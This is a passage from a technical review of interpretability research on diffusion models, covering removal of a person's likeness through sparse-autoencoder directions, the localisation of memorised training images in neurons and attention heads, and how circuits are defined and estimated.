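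At each token position $t$, the method then subtracts the retain group's average code $\mu_t^r$ from the forget group's average $\mu_t^f$, sets all but the chosen features to zero, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\hat d_t$ that points from everyone else towards Musk. For a new prompt with code $z_t$, the method measures how far the code lies in that direction and removes that amount:

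$$
\alpha_t=\max\bigl((z_t-\mu_t^r)\cdot\hat d_t,\;0\bigr),\qquad z_t'=z_t-s\,\alpha_t\,\hat d_t .
$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1. At $s=1$ the edited code has exactly as much of the direction as the retain group's average. If a prompt is already at or below that average, $\alpha_t$ is zero and the method makes no edit.

In an invented example, three features respond respectively to Musk's name, technology executives and portraits, and the method has chosen the first two. The averages at the name's position are $\mu^f=(5,4,2)$ and $\mu^r=(1,1,2)$. Their difference is $(4,3,0)$, which has length 5, so $\hat d=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$.

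- A prompt about Musk has the code $(6,\,3.5,\,2)$. Subtracting $\mu^r$ leaves $(5,\,2.5,\,0)$, so $\alpha=5\times0.8+2.5\times0.6=5.5$. At full strength the code becomes $(1.6,\,0.2,\,2)$.
- A prompt about Bill Gates has the code $(1,3,2)$. Here $\alpha=2\times0.6=1.2$, and the code becomes $(0.04,\,2.28,\,2)$.
- A prompt about a gardener has the code $(0,0,2)$. The product is $-1.4$, so $\alpha=0$ and nothing changes.

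Gates loses a little because he and Musk share the feature for technology executives. A fixed edit, which subtracts 5.5 units of the direction from every prompt, would turn Gates's code into $(-3.4,\,-0.3,\,2)$.

The last step carries the change back into the text encoder:

$$
h_t'=h_t-s\,\alpha_t\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}\hat d_t .
$$

The SAE decodes only the change to its features, so whatever it fails to reconstruct stays in the activation. The edited activation then passes through the text encoder's remaining layers and conditions the denoiser as usual.

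### How well the edit separates neighbours

The researchers generated pictures with and without the edit from the same prompts and seeds, then used ArcFace to compare the faces. An unchanged face would score 1. The average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for their neighbours. When Rubab and colleagues compared real photos, two photos of the same person averaged 0.49 and photos of different people averaged 0.08. Most targets' faces therefore seem to have become someone else's, while the neighbours' faces changed noticeably but probably stayed recognisable.

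These averages come from 38 target pictures and 56 neighbour pictures. They exclude pictures in which ArcFace found no face, which made up 20.8 per cent of the edited target pictures and 3.4 per cent of the neighbours' pictures. The edit may sometimes remove the face, which would mean it affects more than identity.

The comparison also uses the model's own unedited pictures instead of real photos, so it measures how much a face changed, not how much it resembled Musk before or after. Similarity between unedited pictures of the same target from different prompt templates ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66. For a target near the bottom of that range, an edited face could score 0.160 from this normal variation alone. Reference similarity to a real photo, before and after the edit, would measure the loss of likeness more directly.

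*The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) checks whose face remains after removing a person from Arc2Face, a generator that takes a face embedding instead of a prompt. It counts a picture as a match only if the face is similar enough to the person and closer to that person than to six others, three of them close neighbours. Under a similar test, a picture of Messi that had come to look more like Ronaldo would not count as a match, even if it still looked somewhat like Messi.

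Shivam and colleagues compared CFS with six other methods on the same prompts and seeds. Their face score is

$$
\text{face score}=\text{mean}_{\text{targets}}(1-\cos)-\text{mean}_{\text{neighbours}}(1-\cos),
$$

where $\cos$ is the similarity between the edited and unedited face. It is high when the target's face changes much more than the neighbours' faces do. The CLIP score is calculated in a similar way from the drop in similarity between picture and prompt, and also counts damage to prompts that name nobody, such as "conference speaker".

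| Method | What it changes | CLIP score | Face score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | text encoder, by an amount that depends on the prompt | 0.296 | 0.636 |
| Concept Steerers | text encoder, by a fixed amount | 0.279 | −0.077 |
| ESD | denoiser weights, by fine-tuning | 0.262 | 0.138 |
| SAeUron | SAE features in the denoiser | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| UCE | denoiser weights, by a formula | 0.198 | 0.543 |
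| One-Step | denoiser activations, by a fixed amount | 0.106 | 0.136 |
| SLD | guidance | 0.003 | 0.093 |

Concept Steerers comes close to CFS on the CLIP score but does worse than no edit at all on the face score, because it changed the neighbours' faces more than the targets'. A study that relied on CLIP alone would have missed most of this damage.

At full strength, CFS lowered CLIP similarity by 31 per cent for the targets and 1 per cent for everything else. Concept Steerers and ESD erased the targets more, lowering similarity by 48 and 39 per cent, but they also lowered it by 45 and 13 per cent for everything else. On 10,000 ordinary captions, CFS slightly worsened FID, a standard measure of picture quality, from 15.71 to 16.11.

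The comparison favours CFS in one respect, because the researchers chose its layer and number of features by testing them on Musk, who is also one of the eight targets. Layer 9 gave a CLIP score of 0.375 for him, compared with 0.167 at layer 4 and 0.288 at layer 11. On the other hand, they ran every rival that had an adjustable strength at its best setting, while they always ran CFS at full strength.

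### Shared meanings and overlapping people

The Musk direction also responds to phrases that describe him. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 per cent of the signal that his name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55 per cent, while Bill Gates's name produced little. With the edit on, the prompt "A realistic portrait photo of the CEO of Tesla" no longer produced a picture of Musk. By layer 9, the encoder evidently represents some of the different ways of referring to him similarly. The direction may also partly represent his companies, and a prompt about a Tesla car with nobody in it would help show whether it does.

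Most of the directions for different people overlapped little, but those for Ronaldo and Messi overlapped more, and Shivam and colleagues warn that removing one could affect the other. The footballers' names are also close in the text encoder without an SAE. The cosine similarity between their average vectors at layer 9 is 0.460, compared with 0.394 for Obama and Biden and 0.506 for Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman.

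Barack Obama's nearest neighbour by this measure is Michelle Obama, at 0.574, presumably in part because they share a surname. The actress Kerry Washington is third, after Biden, at 0.338, perhaps because both her names are also surnames of American politicians. Closeness in the text encoder therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two people look alike. The researchers did not include Michelle Obama among the four neighbours they tested for her husband, so the results omit the hardest case for him.

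### One feature or dozens?

The researchers varied the number of features and found that removing one was not enough, although it should be if the SAE had a single feature for Musk. With five to 30 features, the CLIP score was nearly zero for every retain weight from 0.1 to 0.8. With 48 features, the score rose to between 0.350 and 0.375, and adding more did not improve it.

This counts against one feature per person, but the way the method ranks features may explain much of it. In CLIP's text encoder, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the start-of-text marker is the same for every prompt. A feature that is active only there has the same average $m$ in both groups and no variation. If the average includes that position, the feature's score is

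$$
S=\frac{(1-\lambda_r)\,m}{\varepsilon},
$$

which is enormous for any retain weight below 1. Such features would take the first places in the ranking, yet they would contribute nothing to the direction, because their two averages cancel.

At a retain weight of exactly 1, their score is zero, and the results look different. Twenty features were enough for a CLIP score of 0.360, although ten still achieved almost nothing (0.003). A feature that responded strongly to Musk and to nobody else should normally be among the first ten at this setting. Its apparent absence is therefore better evidence against a dedicated Musk feature than the need for 48 features is.

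Musk's identity may not be spread evenly over the 20 features. If each supplied a small part, the effect should grow gradually, but it jumps between ten and 20. One or two features in the second ten may cause most of the change, or the picture may change only once the edit passes a certain strength. Removing the features one at a time would help to tell these explanations apart. The researchers tested only Musk's features, so other people's might follow a different pattern.

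### Is the SAE necessary?

The projection also works without an SAE. Shivam and colleagues applied it directly to the 768 numbers at layer 9, with the same people, prompts, seeds and strengths.

| | With SAE | Without SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of the target | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| CLIP score | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| CLIP damage to other prompts | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| Similarity of neighbours' faces to the unedited ones | 0.848 | 0.722 |

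Without the SAE, the edit erased the targets slightly more and got a better CLIP score, but it moved the neighbours' faces nearly twice as far from their originals (0.278, compared with 0.152 with the SAE). A weaker edit in the raw space might do less harm, but the two versions differed by only about 3 per cent in erasure, so weakening the edit enough to match the SAE version's erasure would probably still leave the neighbours' faces further from their originals.

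Subtracting one average from another is therefore enough to find the direction in the encoder's activations that separates Musk from other celebrities. The SAE seems to help by leaving out some of what Musk shares with his neighbours. Similarly, Surkov and colleagues found that simple steering worked well in the denoiser and that SAE features allowed finer edits. The result also fits Celeb Basis and *MagicNaming*, whose name vectors could select a face without an SAE.

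### From the text encoder to the face

CFS shows that the text encoder contains a direction researchers can use to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing a particular person. It doesn't show how the denoiser turns that direction into a face, because Musk's face would disappear whether the text vectors describe his face or only identify him and leave the denoiser's weights to supply its appearance.

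SAEs in the denoiser could help distinguish the two cases. A researcher could generate images of Musk with and without the edit from the same seed, record which denoiser features change, and then switch off only those features while leaving his name intact. If his face disappeared but the picture still showed a man of similar age in the same pose, those features would be good candidates for the part of the denoiser that draws his likeness. The researcher would need SAEs trained on pictures of named people, unlike the ones trained on LAION-COCO captions.

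CFS also cannot show whether the model has a general signal for familiar names. The Musk prompts and the retain prompts all name celebrities, so anything familiar names share would largely cancel when the method subtracts one average from the other. Comparing real names with altered ones, such as "Jodie Foster" with "Jolie Fuster", would keep that signal in the difference.

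## Is a memorised image stored in a few components or spread across the model?

Researchers have got further with image memorisation, where a model copies one training image, than with likenesses of specific people. Copies are easier to study because the output can be compared with a single correct image. In 2023 Ryan Webster published a list of 500 captions that make early versions of Stable Diffusion copy training images, and most of the studies below use it. Researchers also study memorisation because copies can infringe copyright or expose private photos.

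Researchers mostly measure copying with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. It turns each image into a vector, and a cosine similarity above 0.7 between two vectors usually counts as a copy. In verbatim copying, the model reproduces the whole training image almost pixel for pixel from any seed. In template copying, it reproduces only part of the image, such as the outline of a phone case, while colours or patterns vary.

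### Signs that a model is copying

With most prompts, the seed strongly influences the layout of the picture. With a caption that triggers a copy, every seed leads to the same picture, so the text must be steering the denoiser unusually hard. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured this with the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt, which classifier-free guidance already computes. Their score is the average length of that difference over the $T$ denoising steps:

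$$
d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr\rVert_2 .
$$

Data from the first step of generating a single image separated the 500 captions that trigger copying from 2,000 other prompts with an AUC of 0.960. With 32 images and ten steps, the AUC was 0.999.

The same difference shows which tokens trigger a copy, because it changes most when their vectors are altered slightly. Some of these tokens were symbols or trivial words. In one example, removing an artist's name did not stop the copying, but changing the two most important tokens did. Wen and colleagues also mention that Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid imitating a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but that other prompts could still reproduce the photograph. A model can therefore copy a portrait in response to words that have little to do with the person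 in it.

Cross-attention gives another sign. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, found that with ordinary prompts, more than 80 per cent of the attention goes to the start-of-text marker. That marker's vector is the same for every prompt. With a copying caption, much more of the attention stays on particular words, or on the end marker and the padding after it. To measure the spread, they used the entropy of the average attention $\bar a_i$ on each token:

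$$
E_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\log \bar a_i .
$$

The entropy of the attention falls during an ordinary run, as attention concentrates on the start marker, but stays higher when the model copies a training image. For exact copies, the extra attention tends to go to the end marker and padding, which summarise the whole caption. For template copies, it goes more to words that a group of captions share.

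*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses the end marker to find which part of a picture is a copy. This marker normally gets almost no attention at the last denoising step, but in copied pictures it still gets a lot, mainly from the copied regions, so the attention map works as a mask. The mask helps when only part of a picture is a copy, because differences elsewhere can pull the SSCD score below the threshold.

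Attention to the end marker does not reliably identify every kind of copy. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) found that for template copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the end marker received less attention than usual in the early steps and about the normal amount later. They therefore look for whichever tokens receive unusually high attention in each prompt.

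### NeMo and the search for single neurons

These signals reveal that a model is copying, but not which of its components are responsible. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for individual neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A neuron here is one output of a value matrix $W_V$ in a cross-attention layer. They searched seven such layers, in the U-Net's down and middle blocks, because blocking value layers in the up blocks had little effect on copying. For each caption, the method has three steps:

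1. It measures copying from the first denoising step alone. For each of ten seeds, it subtracts the starting noise from the denoiser's first prediction. It then compares the results in pairs with SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity, and takes the highest value. Anything above 0.428 counts as copying. This is the mean plus one standard deviation for 50,000 other captions.
2. It finds neurons that respond unusually strongly or weakly to the caption. If neuron $i$ in layer $l$ has activation $a_i^l$, and its activations for ordinary captions have mean $\mu_i^l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i^l$, its score is
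$$
z_i^l=\frac{a_i^l-\mu_i^l}{\sigma_i^l}.
$$
The method switches off every neuron with $|z|>5$. If the copying persists, it lowers the limit by 0.25 at a time and also adds the most active neurons in each layer, until the SSIM score falls below 0.428.
3. It switches these neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then individually. Those that do not bring the copying back drop off the list.

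The final list had a median of four neurons for verbatim copies and 21 for template copies. Switching off one neuron was enough for 28 captions, and switching off five or fewer was enough for two thirds of the verbatim copies. About a third of the template copies involved 50 or more neurons.

Switching off the listed neurons reduced the median similarity between verbatim copies and their training images from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. With the listed neurons off, the pictures matched their captions about as well as before and varied much more from seed to seed. Even switching off 750 neurons hardly changed the quality of pictures from ordinary captions.

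A single neuron could hardly hold a picture, because in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has only 768 weights, while the latent for one picture has 16,384 numbers. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore describe these neurons as triggering the copying, which other parts of the U-Net then carry out.

The third step may also make the trigger look smaller than it is. Suppose a copy appears only when neurons A and B are both active. With both off, the method switches A back on, no copy appears, and A is dropped from the list. It then switches B on, the copy returns, and B stays on the list. If the method had tested B first, A would have stayed instead. A list with one neuron therefore shows that switching off that neuron is enough to stop the copying, but other neurons may be just as necessary for the copy to appear.

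In the first value layer, neuron 25 was involved in copying several pictures of people, and neuron 221 was involved in copying several podcast covers. Together they accounted for 17 per cent of the verbatim copies. Neuron 25 evidently doesn't represent one person, so a researcher who found it while studying a single portrait could easily misunderstand its role.

### A few attention heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, looked for the same kind of concentration among attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they compared the attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, with the map for the empty prompt, $A^u$. Treating each map as one long vector, they defined the "semantic-control score" as

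$$
S_{l,h}=1-\frac{A^c_{l,h}\cdot A^u_{l,h}}{\lVert A^c_{l,h}\rVert\,\lVert A^u_{l,h}\rVert}.
$$

A head scores close to zero if the prompt hardly changes where the head attends. With captions that make the model copy a memorised image, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers scored much higher than the rest. With ordinary captions, the scores were more even. In deeper layers, the scores differed little between the two kinds of caption.

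To test whether the high-scoring heads cause copying, the researchers weakened three heads at a time in each of these four layers. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads reduced copying the most, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, which Lian and colleagues attribute to the random choices including some high-scoring heads. That is plausible because each layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads, so three random ones include at least one of the top three 82 per cent of the time.

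Their final method is gentler than switching heads off. It takes the difference between a head's output with and without the prompt, $R=H^c-H^u$, and removes the part of $H^c$ that lies in that direction:

$$
\tilde H^c=H^c-\lambda\,\frac{H^c\cdot R}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R .
$$

The table shows the results of changing different groups of layers, with three heads per layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four in 2.0. A lower SSCD score means less copying, and a higher CLIP score means a better match with the caption.

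| Layers changed | SD 1.4, SSCD | SD 1.4, CLIP | SD 2.0, SSCD | SD 2.0, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.267 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.617 | 0.259 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.292 |
| 4–15 | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.370 | 0.235 |

The first four layers matter most. On 500 ordinary captions, the method left CLIP scores almost unchanged, so it doesn't work simply by making the model ignore the prompt. But changing the other 12 layers together also removed more than half of the copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the pictures then matched their captions much less closely. Lian and colleagues suggest that changing an early layer may have a larger effect partly because more of the network comes after it.

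Whether twelve heads count as "a few" also depends on the comparison. They are 9 per cent of the model's 128 cross-attention heads, but more than a third of those in the first four layers.

The chosen heads contained 77 per cent of the neurons that NeMo had found in these layers, compared with an average of 37.5 per cent for three heads picked at random from eight. The two methods therefore place the trigger in fairly similar locations, though both identified it from the same kind of caption.

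Zhao and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with a different method, which reduces attention to the trigger tokens in the middle and down blocks. Applying it to all the heads lowered the similarity of verbatim copies to about 0.1, but applying it only to the heads that focused most sharply on the trigger token did not lower it below about 0.3. The number of heads mattered much less for template copies. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because Zhao and colleagues ranked the heads by a different score and changed less about each head. But heads that attend less strongly to a trigger token evidently pass on its information too.

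There is little evidence about newer models. In Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer, only 32 of the 500 captions produced a similarity above even 0.30. Lian and colleagues reduced the average similarity for these captions from 0.337 to 0.222, but adding random tokens to the prompt reduced it almost as much, to 0.225.

### Copies that survive pruning

NeMo and the head study both test whether a model still copies an image when given the original caption. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the image is still in the model. Two of its lead researchers also led the work on NeMo, so they were partly testing their own earlier conclusion.

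The researchers first pruned the model by permanently setting the suspected weights to zero. One version used NeMo, and another used Wanda, a method from language models, to find important individual weights in the U-Net's feed-forward layers. They then searched for other text vectors, which need not correspond to any written prompt, that would make the pruned model produce the same training image. The table shows the share of images that each model copied in at least one of ten attempts.

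| Model | With the original caption | With other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| SD 1.4, pruned with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| SD 2.0, pruned with NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| SD 2.0, pruned with Wanda | 0% | 53% |

A flexible enough search might force a model to draw any picture, even one it had never learned. The researchers therefore ran the same search on training images the model had not memorised, and it produced no close copies. A search at least ten times as long could reproduce these images too, so the test depends on how quickly the search finds a trigger. For memorised images, it usually found one well within the limit, which is good evidence that pruning had left most of the information in place.

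Kowalczuk and colleagues make two further arguments against local storage. They found 100 triggers for one image, and the activations these produced in the first denoising step differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised images. They also ran NeMo and Wanda separately on each trigger to see whether each method would select the same weights. For any two triggers, Wanda's selections overlapped by less than 60 per cent in most layers. NeMo's overlapped by about 60 per cent in the first layer, which contained most of the neurons it selected. For both methods, the overlap was little higher than for captions of different images.

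The activation result is weaker evidence for NeMo's layers than it looks, because a value layer multiplies the text vectors by a fixed matrix. Different text vectors will normally give different activations there, even if they have the same effect on the rest of the network. The researchers found similar differences throughout the U-Net, which is more informative. But they compared activations only at the first denoising step, and the activations might become more alike in later steps, as the same picture forms.

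The disagreement over "local" memory is partly about what the word means. NeMo's results are good evidence that the route from a particular caption to a copy often passes through a few neurons. This is compatible with *Finding DoRI*, which shows that other routes remain when this one is blocked, and that the model still contains the information needed to draw the image. The second result doesn't prove that the image is spread evenly over all the weights, because it might be concentrated in convolutional or other layers that neither pruning method touched.

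Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the memorised images by fine-tuning all the model's weights, using many triggers for each image and training the model to respond with similar but not identical pictures. Afterwards, the search could recover only 2 per cent of the images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6 per cent in 2.0. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, did not work. The researchers take this as a sign that removal requires changes across the whole model. The result is suggestive, but fine-tuning all the weights can't show which changes were necessary.

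In October 2025, Kowalczuk and colleagues still used the subtitle "Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Not Local" for their study. For the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they changed it to the more cautious "Discovery of Retained Images in Diffusion Models", but kept their main conclusion that memorisation is "not inherently local".

Lian and colleagues do not answer this objection in their head study. They tested their method only with the original captions and do not cite *Finding DoRI*. Unlike pruning, their method chooses the heads afresh for each prompt, so it might adapt to a new trigger. Running it on the triggers from *Finding DoRI* would show whether it does. Even if it worked, it would only suppress the copy during generation, and the information would remain in the weights.

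### From one photo to a likeness

A memorised image often has a single caption, whereas a person's likeness is learned from many photos with different captions and must carry over to new scenes. There is some reason to expect the two to differ inside the model as well.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a very simple denoiser with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2[W_1^{\top}x]_+$, where the brackets replace negative numbers with zero. They proved that if the training data contains one image many times, the network can store a scaled copy of it, $r\,x_i$, as a single column of weights. When the image appears with added noise $\sigma\epsilon$, almost all the activation is then in one neuron:

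$$
h\approx\bigl(0,\dots,0,\;r\,x_i\cdot(x_i+\sigma\epsilon),\;0,\dots,0\bigr).
$$

If the training data instead contains many different images of a similar kind, a group of columns can learn the main ways they vary, and the activation is spread over several neurons. One network can both copy the duplicates and generalise from the rest. When the researchers trained such a network on face photos, the photos were visible in its weights if there were five of them, but not if there were 10,000.

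Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed a similar pattern. Copied pictures produced a few very large activations, which alone separated 500 copied pictures from 500 others with an AUC of 0.987, without using the prompt. When the researchers steered the activations towards a new style, ordinary pictures changed gradually, whereas copied ones changed little at first and then abruptly.

By this account, a person known from hundreds of different photos should involve a group of neurons that also represents how those photos vary. That fits the gradual blending between people in *MagicNaming*, and the 20 or more features that Shivam and colleagues needed to remove Elon Musk. It also fits NeMo's larger counts for template copies, which vary more than verbatim ones. But the theory assumes clearly separate groups of images, and photos of two middle-aged actresses overlap heavily. It also shows only that such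 solutions exist, not that training a large model leads to them.

NeMo would need a different measure of success for people. It measures similarity between seeds in the first denoising step, when little more than the rough layout is visible. "Jodie Foster on a bicycle" should give different layouts from different seeds, and her features may form much later. A search for her likeness would have to compare finished faces, as the dispersion measure does. Each test would then take far longer, because NeMo's average of about 14 seconds for a verbatim copy depends on running only one step per seed.

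Copying an image and depicting a specific person may also depend on different layers. The first four cross-attention layers had the strongest effects on copying, but in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues changed which monarch appeared by changing the prompt for two layers starting at layer 6. Zarei and colleagues studied celebrities in diffusion transformers using whole blocks, so their results don't help to compare individual heads or neurons.

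The result from *Finding DoRI* probably applies to faces too. If a single photo has many triggers, a face learned from hundreds of captioned photos is unlikely to have only one, and Celeb Basis produced chosen faces without using names. A researcher would therefore have to try other ways of generating Foster's face before concluding that a component stores her likeness.

Memorised images can also distort a study of likenesses. If a prompt with Foster's name makes the model reproduce one publicity portrait, the four test pictures will have low dispersion and high reference similarity, as they would if the model had learned her face. Wen and colleagues' score could flag such prompts before the search begins, and the bright-ending mask could show whether the face is part of the copy.

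## What makes a set of components a circuit, and where have circuits been found?

Researchers have linked neurons, heads and layers to copied images and famous faces, but a circuit also includes the connections between such components. For "Jodie Foster", one attention head might copy information from her surname to the image positions where a face is forming, and a later layer might use that information to draw the shape of her jaw. A researcher could identify both components correctly and still be wrong about the connection between them, because the head's output might affect the picture through some other layer.

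*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for networks that classify images. Most earlier work on such networks looked for important neurons, which shows what information is present but not how it travels. The paper instead defines a circuit as a set of connections. In a transformer, each attention head and each MLP (a small network that processes every position separately) adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Later components take their input from that total, so every component is connected to every later one.

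A researcher can therefore change a single connection and leave the others alone. Let $x$ be the Foster prompt, $\tilde x$ the Fuster prompt, and $r_u$ the output that component $u$ adds to the stream. To test a circuit $C$, she gives each component $v$ the input

$$
\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u\to v\,\in\,C} r_u(x)+\sum_{u\to v\,\notin\,C} r_u(\tilde x).
$$

Information from the Foster run then travels only through the circuit's connections, while all other connections carry the values from the Fuster run.

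### Faithful, complete and minimal

A circuit is faithful if it produces the behaviour almost as well as the whole model. Żukowska and colleagues require the drop in performance to stay below a chosen tolerance. If the full model reaches a reference similarity of 0.45 for Foster and the circuit alone reaches 0.42, the circuit is faithful for any tolerance above 0.03.

The result depends on whether the researcher sets the rest of the model's components to zero, to their average values, or to their values from another prompt. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. For faces, zeroing might ruin the whole picture, whereas using values from the Fuster run should leave a normal face without the likeness.

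Some tests are also too lenient. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this overstated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

Faithfulness alone is not enough, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, and a faithful circuit can still omit a backup. The usual definitions of two further criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), a study of how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Let $F$ measure the behaviour, $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components,

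$$
\bigl|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\bigr|
$$

is small. In words, removing the same components from the circuit and from the model should have the same effect. Suppose either head A or head B can supply Foster's face, and a proposed circuit includes only A. It passes the faithfulness test. But removing A destroys the likeness in the circuit and not in the full model, where B takes over, so the circuit is incomplete.

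A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For each component $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which

$$
\bigl|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\bigr|
$$

is large. The set $K$ matters because of backups. If the circuit contains both A and B, removing either one changes nothing, and both look unnecessary. Once B is gone, removing A destroys the face, which shows that A belongs in the circuit.

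Researchers can rarely check completeness in full because a circuit with 20 components has more than a million subsets, so they usually test a sample of them. Makou and colleagues point out that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

### Estimating every connection at once

Finding a circuit by activation patching means testing connections one at a time. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 connections from one head to a head in a later layer, not counting the MLPs. With 14 denoising steps, testing each connection separately at each step would take more than 130,000 runs for a single prompt and seed.

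Edge attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Let $m$ be a score for the output, such as the similarity to Foster. Patching the connection from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $r_u(\tilde x)-r_u(x)$. The estimated effect on the score is

$$
\hat\Delta_{u\to v}=\bigl(r_u(\tilde x)-r_u(x)\bigr)\cdot\nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v} m .
$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v} m$ measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each number of $v$'s input. Multiplying it by the actual change gives the effect that patching would have if the response stayed proportional, which is a first-order Taylor approximation. One Foster run, one Fuster run and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients) are enough to apply the formula to every connection.

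The estimate fails when the response isn't proportional. Suppose the later layers draw Foster's jaw whenever a signal is above 2, and the signal is 5 in the Foster run and 0 in the Fuster run. Patching the connection would remove the jaw. But a change from 5 to 4.9 makes no difference, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors in language models. They used the version of the method that scores whole components, which relies on the same approximation. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they compared the estimates with real patching for the five components with the largest true effects. The average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread in true effects.

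Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responded to the change, not from the component itself. Zhang and Wang therefore add the next term of the Taylor series,

$$
\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}}=\nabla_a m\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta ,
$$

where $a$ is the component's activation, $\delta$ is the change in it, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

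With five steps, the error on sentences like the one about Mary and John fell from 15–22 per cent to 3–18 per cent. On fact-recall tasks, it fell only from 42–69 per cent to 32–64 per cent. Drawing Foster is probably more like recalling a fact about a named thing than like tracking who gave whom a drink, so the method may do worst when used to find circuits that recognise specific people.

Estimates can be far off in size and still rank components fairly well. In GPT-2, the uncorrected estimates identified 19 of the 20 most important heads for the Mary and John task, missing one that ranked seventh by true effect and 27th by estimate. Researchers could therefore use the estimates to draw up a generous list of candidates and then patch each one properly.

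### Two heads that place a square

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* gives the clearest example of a circuit in an image generator. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small diffusion transformers on 10,000 synthetic pictures with captions such as "red square is above blue circle". Each picture contained two of three shapes, in red and blue, and the captions covered eight spatial relations. The largest model had 12 layers with 12 heads each.

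One version used a deliberately simple text encoder that gave every word a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the caption. The vector for "above" therefore contained no information about the rest of the caption, so the denoiser had to combine the words itself. Wang and colleagues found that it used two cross-attention heads to do this.

The relation head, in layer 2, links words such as "above" to places in the image. Its weights give "above" a high attention score near the top of the image and gradually lower scores further down. Its map of scores for "below and to the right" is the sum of its maps for "below" and "right". The head is active from the first denoising step, before any object is visible, and it adds a kind of tag to the positions where the first object should go.

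The object head, in layer 4, is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14. At the tagged positions, it attends to the word for the right shape and brings in the information needed to draw that shape.

Wang and colleagues then switched off each head's attention to the relevant words. Relation accuracy fell from 67 to 33 per cent when they did this to the relation head, and shape accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent when they did it to the object head. Doing the same to other heads had little effect.

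These two results show only that both heads matter. To test whether they are connected, the researchers fed the object head an artificial input made of position codes and the relation head's output. The object head then attended to "square" from the tagged positions, but this pattern was weak without the relation head's output. This is direct evidence that the object head uses the relation head's output. Most studies of faces and copied images lack such evidence.

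The evidence does not yet meet the criteria for a full circuit. Wang and colleagues call the two heads a minimal circuit, but they did not neutralise the rest of the model to test whether these heads are enough on their own. Other components must be contributing, because relation accuracy of 33 per cent is well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight relations, and most shapes were still correct without the object head. The injection test measured where the second head attends, but not whether cutting the connection during generation would misplace the square.

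### The same task with another text encoder

When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of denoiser with T5, the denoiser learned the task about equally well but solved it differently. T5 mixes information between words, so the vector for the second shape in the caption also contains the relation. Hiding the relation word from the denoiser had little effect, but hiding the second shape word cut the accuracy of shapes, colour matching and relations by 50 per cent.

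The researchers split the vector for the second shape word into parts for that shape, its colour, the other shape and the relation. They subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

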